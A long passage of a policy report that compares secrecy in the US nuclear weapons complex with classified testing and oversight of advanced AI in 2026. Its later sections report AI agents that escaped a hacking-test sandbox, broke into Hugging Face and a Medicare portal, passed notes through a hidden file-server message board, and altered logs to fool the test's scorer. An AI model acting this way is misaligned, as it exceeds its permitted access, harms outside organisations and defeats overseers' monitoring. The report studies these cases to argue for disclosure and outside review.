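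By 2025 the program had paid out more than $25 billion. It is the most generous of the reforms and has probably reached the most people, but it gives workers no say in how the plants operate.

### Cleanup and oversight now

DOE has finished work at more than 90 of its 107 cleanup sites, including Fernald, where the cleanup cost $4.4 billion and was completed in 2006, but the largest sites remain. DOE estimates its future environmental costs at more than $500 billion, not far below the roughly $600 billion in today's money spent building and running the complex's plants. In 2022 it estimated that finishing Hanford alone would cost between $300 billion and $641 billion, with work continuing well into the second half of the century. The original 1989 agreement with Washington State and EPA called for Hanford to start turning its tank waste into glass in 1999, but it did not start until October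 2025.

At Oak Ridge, the concentration of mercury in the creek has fallen by 85 percent since the 1980s, according to *History of mercury use and environmental contamination*, but methylmercury in the fish has generally not declined. Residents still use the legal tools of the 1980s. In August 2024, the Foundation for Global Sustainability and other local groups notified DOE and EPA that they intended to sue under the Superfund law over Oak Ridge's landfills for cleanup waste (*Notice of Intent to Sue*, 2024).

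Federal oversight has weakened since then. In January 2025 the Safety Board fell to two members, one short of a quorum, and one member's term was due to end that October. Without a quorum, the staff can keep inspecting plants and reporting problems, but the board cannot issue formal recommendations, the only step that requires the Secretary to respond.

In July 2025 DOE withdrew most of its binding regulations on environmental reviews, the studies that federal law still requires before major projects, and replaced them with guidance that it can change more easily. In January 2026, according to press reports, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the department to abandon the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Supporters of the change argue that the principle is expensive and prevents little or no harm at very low doses. The legal limit for DOE's workers is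 5 rem a year, and most received far less under the old principle.

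## Which parts of AI development are now secret, and which might become so?

Private companies build the most advanced American AI systems, largely with their own money, so AI has no equivalent of the government-owned weapons complex. But in June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up classified tests of those systems, and the White House has since refused to publish the unclassified rules for reviewing the systems before release. Some people want to build advanced AI in a secret national project, but there is no public evidence that the United States has started one.

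Discussions of AI secrecy often confuse three different things.

| | What is secret | What keeps it secret | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified tests of commercial models | How the government measures a model's hacking ability, and some of the results | Classification, with criminal penalties | Ordered in June 2026 |
| Commercial secrecy | Training methods, internal tests, unreleased models | Trade secret law and employment contracts | Normal practice |
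| A classified government project to build advanced AI | Potentially everything, including its existence | Classification | Proposed |

The general order on classification, issued in 2009, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They cannot classify a company's model just because it is dangerous, though they can classify the results of their own tests on it. AI has no counterpart to the born-classified rule for nuclear data.

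### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Most of it deals with defending computer networks. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing process and a voluntary framework for companies.

A "classified benchmarking process" tests AI models' cyber capabilities by scoring them on a set of tasks. Agencies use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers and researchers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

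Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing would be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and it can help choose those partners. Partners such as power companies may get a model before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Section 3 does not authorize requiring a license or permit to release a model.

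The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Companies had reasons to cooperate anyway. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that while officials were writing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. She thinks the companies probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

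There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests themselves. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the arrangement but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A company that knew the tasks could also train its model to pass or fail them. These are weaker reasons for hiding the threshold. De Mooy notes that export control rules have for decades included simple public limits, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government kept its own assessment methods secret.

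One possible public limit is the amount of computation used in training. For a standard model this is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. With a trillion adjustable values, a model reaches $10^{26}$ operations, the line in an earlier federal rule, after about 17 trillion tokens. A company can do that sum before training starts. But computation is a poor measure of danger, since cheap additional training can make a model much better at hacking without pushing it over the line. De Mooy therefore wants a public limit only as a first screen, with classified tests behind it.

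### A framework that few people can read

In early August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* noted that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official replied that just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". ACHRE would have called withholding the unclassified framework informal secrecy.

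Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On August 4 officials showed the final version to a group of companies at the White House but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working from memory.

The public knows about the framework from people who attended those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* on its contents, it covers closed models (those whose developers do not let others download them) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. This is hard to reconcile with a precise classified threshold, and may mean that officials decide case by case. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Employees' access would be limited, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't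 happy*, takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals did not cover.

Smaller companies told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Critics who disagree about how much to regulate AI agreed that the rules should be public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook does not work if only the companies know what is in it.

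In September, another Axios *Scoop* reported that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by unreleased models. That gap had become hard to ignore over the summer, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. One of the models involved was unreleased.

The legal group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a Protect Democracy court filing (2026). On September 1 the group sued that office and three others, according to its article *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also asked for a preliminary injunction.

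### Did the government's testing center stop publishing?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests companies' models and has published some of its findings. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order. The article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people and cited no document. Later accounts mostly repeat it. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish, and his office's letter (2026) cites the Journal as its source.

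CAISI did not stop publishing completely. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), released a CAISI assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17. On July 23 NIST released an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it updated the page on August 12. On August 13 Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask why CAISI had been blocked from publishing. His letter cited the Kimi K3 assessment.

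That assessment covered hacking, as does the classified benchmark. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the most capable closed models succeeded in 6 or 7. The government evidently thinks it can publish some results of this kind without helping an enemy.

Both July assessments were of Chinese models. The instruction was probably real, but it may have applied only to American models, or officials may have made exceptions. Khanna also cited reports that CAISI no longer published its findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which the administration's own AI plan had asked for. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent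 leader. Its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

CAISI still tests models, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no company or agency has to act on CAISI's findings. Its published assessments were therefore one of its few sources of influence.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named with his preferred term for AI, to coordinate federal policy. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the head of the intelligence agencies would lead the force and that it would consult consumers, religious organizations and companies, among others. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 16 that the force had begun work and had told AI companies to report incidents. If the 120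 days started around then, they end in mid-February 2027.

The Force is drawing up recommendations. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in an interview reported by MeriTalk that the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards and that the government could check compliance. Reports to the Force and auditors' reports to boards might not be made public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and a senior Pentagon official showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy.

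The most recent step came on December 3, when the Force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date.

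### What companies keep to themselves, and what states make them disclose

Much of what outsiders do not know about advanced AI is information that companies choose not to publish. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former researcher who claimed that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs" and that companies were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to it. This is one anonymous person's account, and the companies have since shared more with federal agencies. The companies still decide how much access to give outside evaluators and can stop working with them.

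Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI models, but some states have. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) mentions such laws in California and New York, and a draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Publication | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a model | Large developers must publish their safety plans |
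| Incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |

Both laws rely mainly on disclosure rather than outside audits. California lets companies black out trade secrets and anything that would harm national security, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. But it counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, which may be why Axios found that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

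These laws would be of little use against a federal project unless Congress let states enforce them there. Ohio tried to fine the Department of Energy over Fernald and failed because Congress had not allowed it.

### Proposals for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea of a government AI project in a June 2024 essay. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

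Harris and Harris, of the consulting firm Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how such a project might run and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They argue for one mainly as a way to prevent theft. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, so any advance there may help China before it helps the US government. They propose new, heavily guarded data centers, alongside operations to disrupt foreign rivals. They leave open whether the government should nationalize the labs or hire them as contractors. The claims about theft are hard to check because many come from unnamed insiders and parts of the published report are blacked out.

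The report does treat oversight as a serious problem. Its summary warns that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would concentrate power in ways existing checks and balances were not designed to handle. It calls for rules "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" to prevent any person or small group from using the technology unchecked, and for a way to share its benefits with ordinary Americans. It also accepts that such systems may be impossible to control. But a chain of command mainly determines who may give orders, and would not by itself make anyone outside the project responsible for checking whether the system was safe.

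The government could also move toward secret development gradually. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, the president directed agencies to make the most advanced commercial models widely available to national security staff and to help companies secure their data centers. Under such arrangements, companies could end up doing a lot of classified work without anyone announcing a national project.

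### Who could lawfully look inside?

Several groups already have legal ways to examine a classified program, and most of them could probably examine an AI project. Which groups mattered most would depend on whether a military, intelligence or civilian agency ran the project.

| Who | What the law gives them | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress's intelligence committees | The President must keep them informed of intelligence activities | For covert action, he can restrict notice to eight congressional leaders |
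| Armed services and defense appropriations committees | The Pentagon must report on its most restricted programs | The Defense Secretary can limit some details to each committee's chair and senior minority member |
| Inspectors general | Power to audit and investigate their own departments | The Defense Secretary, among others, can stop an inquiry on security grounds, which the inspector general then reports to Congress |
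| GAO | A broad right to federal agencies' records | It cannot sue for records on activities the President designates as foreign intelligence |
| Employees | A protected route to an inspector general, and from there to the intelligence committees | They cannot lawfully give classified details to the press |
| Judges | Power to read classified evidence in private | The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case |

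These people could also ask about the NSA's classified benchmark. Hickok complains that Executive Order 14409 gives GAO no role, requires no unclassified summary for Congress, and leaves no way to get information through records requests. She is right that the order creates no such duties, but it cannot take away GAO's statutory powers, and the Freedom of Information Act still applies. The Act exempts properly classified records, so requests are much more promising for the framework than for the benchmark.

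Congress may soon use its powers more actively. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. From January, their committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the President's agreement. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so passing a law the President vetoes would require about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reports to Congress and protection for AI whistleblowers might attract that much support.

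## What does the nuclear record predict for classified AI development?

If the United States develops advanced AI under classification, the nuclear cases suggest that staff will notice some dangerous failures long before the people affected hear about them. The AI incidents of 2026 fit this expectation, although they happened at private companies and did not involve classification. But one of them also shows that a company hacked by AI agents may notice within days, unlike a family drinking contaminated milk. The nuclear cases are much weaker evidence of how often such failures would happen.

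Writers who compare AI with the bomb usually mean the wartime Manhattan Project, not Hanford's iodine or the drums at Rocky Flats. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, an opinion piece, argues that the bomb project's secrecy damaged public trust and democratic institutions, and that an AI version would repeat the mistake. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, complains that secrecy kept Congress from examining the bomb project while its cost rose from an estimated $400 million to $2 billion, and that it hid a change of purpose, from deterring a German bomb to attacking Japan. He was not writing about AI, but the same complaints would apply to it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes with AI in mind and warns against expecting events to unfold the same way twice.

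The four predictions below and their tests are inferences from Hanford, Nevada, Rocky Flats and the radiation experiments. None of these three authors makes them in this form.

### Four predictions

| If | Then expect | Because | It would be wrong if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The officials who run a project decide what to withhold | They withhold embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones | Silence protects them at once, and nobody reviews it | A reviewer who saw everything found that they released embarrassing incidents as readily as harmless ones |
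| Safety staff report only within the project | Their warnings do not reach the people at risk | Those people have no clearance and do not know what to ask | Most affected outsiders heard within a month of staff noticing |
| The managers who set the schedule also judge safety | They carry on through warnings | They pay for a delay, and others pay for an accident | They repeatedly accepted long delays before any outsider knew of a problem |
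| A serious incident happens | Someone outside the project starts the process that makes it public | Insiders need permission to speak | The project itself published the first account of most serious incidents, unprompted |

The one-month limit is arbitrary, but a prediction needs some limit to be testable. A bigger difficulty is that outsiders can't check these predictions while a program stays secret. An inspector general could get around this by publishing a yearly list of incidents with three dates for each: when it happened, when staff noticed, and when they told the people affected. The list would reveal very little about the models.

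The government already has a definition it could use to count control incidents. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or controls. The document also defines near-misses.

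### Three disclosure times

The Green Run took place in December 1949, and the documents that exposed it began to come out in February 1986, a little over 36 years later.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards, and the agents were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they got out on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. On July 17 OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. It found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were behind the attack, and said so publicly the next day.

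The third case began earlier but came out later. On June 18 (June 19 in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12 but did not tell the Australian government until September 10. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

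| | Green Run | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | December 2–3, 1949 | July 11–13, 2026 | June 18, 2026 |
| Operator knew | Beforehand | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Operator told those affected | Never | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public knew | 1986 | July 16; the culprit on July 21 | Late September |
| Who started the disclosure | A reporter and citizens' groups | The victim | OpenAI, in a review after the Hugging Face attack |

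Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the total delay in the Medicare case, which has two parts:

$$84 \text{ days} = \underbrace{55}_{\text{to find out}} + \underbrace{29}_{\text{to tell}}$$

OpenAI may have found out before August 12, in which case it took longer to disclose what it knew. Better monitoring would shorten the time to discovery, and a legal duty to report would shorten the time from discovery to disclosure. Hanford's staff released the Green Run gas on purpose, so they knew about it from the start, and the full 36-year delay was in disclosing it.

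Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He now thinks it is better to inform people early "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### What classification would have changed

The Green Run really was secret, but classification may not have delayed its disclosure much before 1967. The Freedom of Information Act took effect only that year, and until then an unclassified report could have stayed in Hanford's files just as long. Classification was a bigger obstacle after 1967, when outsiders could demand unclassified files.

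Classification might have hidden who attacked Hugging Face, but not the attack itself, because the company had its own records of the intrusion and no duty to keep a government secret. OpenAI made the connection by finding stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asking Hugging Face about them. A classified project might have needed clearance from its security officers before asking. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name in its own evidence, so investigators would probably have identified OpenAI eventually, but they could have kept that secret too.

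Hiding the attacker might also have hidden other incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI learned of the Australian breaches in a review that followed the Hugging Face revelations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents.

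Classification would have mattered most in the Medicare case. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not noticed the breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A classified American project could still have warned Canberra through intelligence channels, perhaps faster than through a public inbox. But Australians would then have depended on two governments to tell them, and both would have had reasons to keep quiet.

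### Why the AI delays look short

The comparison is unfair to the nuclear complex in one respect, because the list of AI incidents leaves out any that are still secret, and those would have the longest delays. Any incident from June 2026 that the public knows about in December 2026 took less than six months to come out. The same list for Hanford, drawn up in December 1950, would also have shown no long delays, because the Green Run was still secret.

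The nuclear cases are biased in a different way. People know about Hanford and Rocky Flats because things went wrong there. The four histories would read the same whether the failures came from five secret programs or a hundred. So although they are good evidence of how secrecy can prolong a failure, we can learn little from them about how often secret programs fail. The Navy's reactors suggest that a secret program can be safe, though outsiders have to take much of that record on trust. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of secret programs compiled without regard to how they turned out.

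The nuclear record implies that if a classified AI project has a serious failure, the people in charge will probably be able to hide it for longer than a company could. It does not show that such a project will probably have a failure like Hanford's.

### How the predictions have held up so far

The second prediction, that warnings stay inside the organization, has the most support. Around May 26, eight weeks before the public announcement, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's report. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the people on call advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. By then agents were using an internal file server as a message board. When OpenAI took that server offline on July 5, the leaders handling incidents still did not understand what the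 message board meant.

In this case the warnings did not reach the company's own leaders, though no secrecy law prevented this. Compartmentalization would probably have made that worse by restricting which staff could share what they knew. At Hanford, specialists read their measurements and understood at least part of the problem, whereas OpenAI had the records of the Medicare breach for weeks before anyone there is known to have looked at them. Its review covered billions of agent runs, far more than people could read.

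The third prediction, about schedules, has weaker support. OpenAI removed the shared password the agents had been using, blocked the weak points it knew of, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The next day, agents got out again through an unknown flaw. An outside inspector might have approved the same fixes. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. This shows that a company can halt its own work, but OpenAI did so only after the incident had drawn worldwide attention.

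The third prediction does not yet apply to the government's classified tests, because the NSA does not build the models or set the companies' schedules. But the NSA has its own interests, and an agency that wants to use a model may not be the best judge of whether it is safe. A columnist at Semafor thinks the main value of the testing arrangement is to give the government a head start, including for its own cyberattacks. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing.

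Evidence is mixed on the first prediction, that secrecy comes to cover embarrassing information. On September 18, three days after Services Australia took the portal offline, its information security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". The agency was still checking its logs, so he may have had a security reason. But the emails show that a minister's staff worried OpenAI would go public first. The Prime Minister announced the breach within about a week, so any concealment was brief.

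The White House will not publish its unclassified rules for reviewing models. The Semafor columnist suggests that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. If so, the secrecy does more to spare the government the embarrassment of looking unprepared than to protect security.

On December 2, 2026, by contrast, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA jointly announced that AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), they did not name the systems, but they said that the threat was not immediate and widespread and urged companies to upgrade. Naming the systems before anyone had replaced them would have helped attackers. Officials at Hanford could have warned about fish in the Columbia River in the same way, by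 stating the danger and leaving out the sensitive figures.

Modern rules should also make the most blatant abuses of classification rarer. The 2009 order on classification forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, so a memo like the AEC's from 1947 would now be evidence of a violation. The prediction is therefore more likely to come true through informal secrecy, which no such rule covers.

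The fourth prediction holds only in a weak form. OpenAI told Australia about a breach that no outsider had found, whereas the AEC never made such a disclosure to the families near Hanford. But OpenAI found the breach only because a victim's announcement had led to a review. Most of the detail about the Australian response came out because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's emails, and the government tabled almost 100 pages of them on November 23.

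### Differences that matter

Radioactive contamination can leave evidence outside a weapons site for decades, as plutonium did in the soil near Rocky Flats. The best evidence of what an AI agent did is usually a computer log, which the project that ran the agent can delete and the agent itself may try to alter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the Hugging Face attack. They found the agents had put a great deal of effort into changing the records of their own actions so that the test's automatic scorer would not catch them cheating, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

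If someone keeps the logs, though, they are far better evidence than anything from Hanford. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025. A stored transcript records an agent's actions word for word, while the Hanford researchers had to ask elderly mothers how much milk their children drank. Investigators can also rerun a saved model to see whether it repeats the behavior. A rule against destroying logs or models after an incident would therefore be very valuable.

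Victims are less reliable at exposing failures than the Hugging Face case suggests. Hugging Face is a technology company and caught the intrusion quickly, while Services Australia missed one. Other failures might not affect any outsiders. If a model sabotaged work on a classified network, for example, no victim would be free to disclose it.

Ord points out that companies may lead in AI, whereas national programs led the development of the bomb. That would probably make failures harder to conceal for long. In 1950 hardly anyone outside the weapons complex understood plutonium, but thousands of people outside any one AI company can study similar models. A fault in a secret model may also appear in a public one. Concealment would become easier if a national project hired most of those people or moved far ahead of the commercial models.

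Oversight law is much stronger than in 1949, but most of its provisions for public scrutiny don't cover classified material. Congressional committees with clearances can review classified work, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could too, and it accomplished little. Oversight of unclassified work also has gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had never released it.

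Of the differences between nuclear weapons work and AI development, speed makes secrecy most dangerous. The iodine released at Hanford decayed within a few months, but a fault in an AI model can pass into the next one. OpenAI reported that the agents that built a second message board on July 8 came from a model whose training had overlapped with the first board and its route to the internet. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Agents had begun leaving each other notes in mid-May, and about eight weeks later the habit returned in a form that OpenAI's first fixes did not prevent. A correction made after 36 years, or even 84 days, could come too late for several later models.

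### The case for secrecy

The best argument for classifying AI work is that theft could be a worse disaster than anything secrecy would hide. Arnold (2025) makes this argument in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, though he has written at length about the harms of government secrecy. He thinks Chinese intelligence is very likely targeting American AI labs, and cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours. He believes China could gain lasting military and economic dominance if it obtained human-level AI first, by theft or otherwise. Publishing safety reports does not prevent espionage. Secure data centers take years to build, so he thinks waiting for proof of the danger would mean acting too late.

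The nuclear comparison strengthens this argument in a way Arnold does not mention. Wellerstein notes that the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge took about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money and Los Alamos only 4 percent. A spy who copied every design at Los Alamos still lacked the expensive plants. Stealing an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gives the thief the finished product, which needs only computers to run. The thief could also remove whatever safeguards the developer had built in, so theft endangers the public as well as American power.

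Publishing science can also help a rival. In March and April 1939, French physicists published papers on nuclear chain reactions even though Leo Szilard had tried to persuade them not to. Ord records that a secret German meeting on fission took place on April 29, a week after the second paper.

Classification might also prevent some accidents. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the sealed buildings where the government handles its most sensitive secrets on computers cut off from outside networks. Agents in such a building would have had much more trouble reaching Hugging Face. The fence at Hanford protected the secret but did not stop the iodine from spreading, whereas isolating AI systems this way could both protect secrets and contain the agents.

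Wellerstein points out that the bomb project's secrecy kept Congress and the public uninformed but did not stop Soviet spies from penetrating it deeply. That is a reason to doubt that classifying documents stops spies, but it does not show that better-guarded buildings and computers would fail. Strict clearance rules could also exclude some of the people most likely to spot a project's mistakes. By some counts, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and the government might be unable to clear many of them.

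Arnold's argument for secrecy is convincing when applied to model weights and the methods used to build the most dangerous models. It does not justify hiding that an agent broke into an Australian website, because a foreign spy would learn little from knowing that the accident happened or when.

### Can a secure project allow outside review?

Arnold would match secrecy to a model's risk. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. For intermediate-risk models, he proposes public transparency and safety evaluations, with the state enforcing secrecy only for especially sensitive things like weights and new algorithms. The riskiest models would require cleared staff, secure government-audited data centers, and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary. But if the government also ran the work on the riskiest models,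 its auditors would need to answer to someone other than the project's managers, or the arrangement would resemble the AEC's.

Only small groups would have to work under the strictest security rules. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research institute RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work in a lab does not require direct access to the weights of its best model.

Outside reviewers could work inside such a facility. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Without revealing any model weights, the researchers published estimates that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had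 joined the attack.

METR wants investigators to have more than that. The Decoder lists the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Reviewers could do all of this inside a guarded building, as long as they could publish their conclusions.

GAO took a similar approach with ordinary chatbots. Its investigators got around the safeguards on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO released its conclusions in November 2026 but withheld the prompts and methods, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Anyone can test these public products, so the example shows only that a reviewer can report a danger without revealing how to reproduce it.

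The METR review depended on OpenAI's permission, and this was its weakness. OpenAI requested the review and limited the period it covered. The reviewers give their dates as June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May. Two critics quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

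A classified version of that body might also depend on the project's sponsor for its clearances or budget. The AEC's successor used its control of money and data to cut off Thomas Mancuso in 1977. The government would also have to clear investigators in advance, because background checks can take months or years. Investigators who applied after an incident would arrive long after the next model had finished training.
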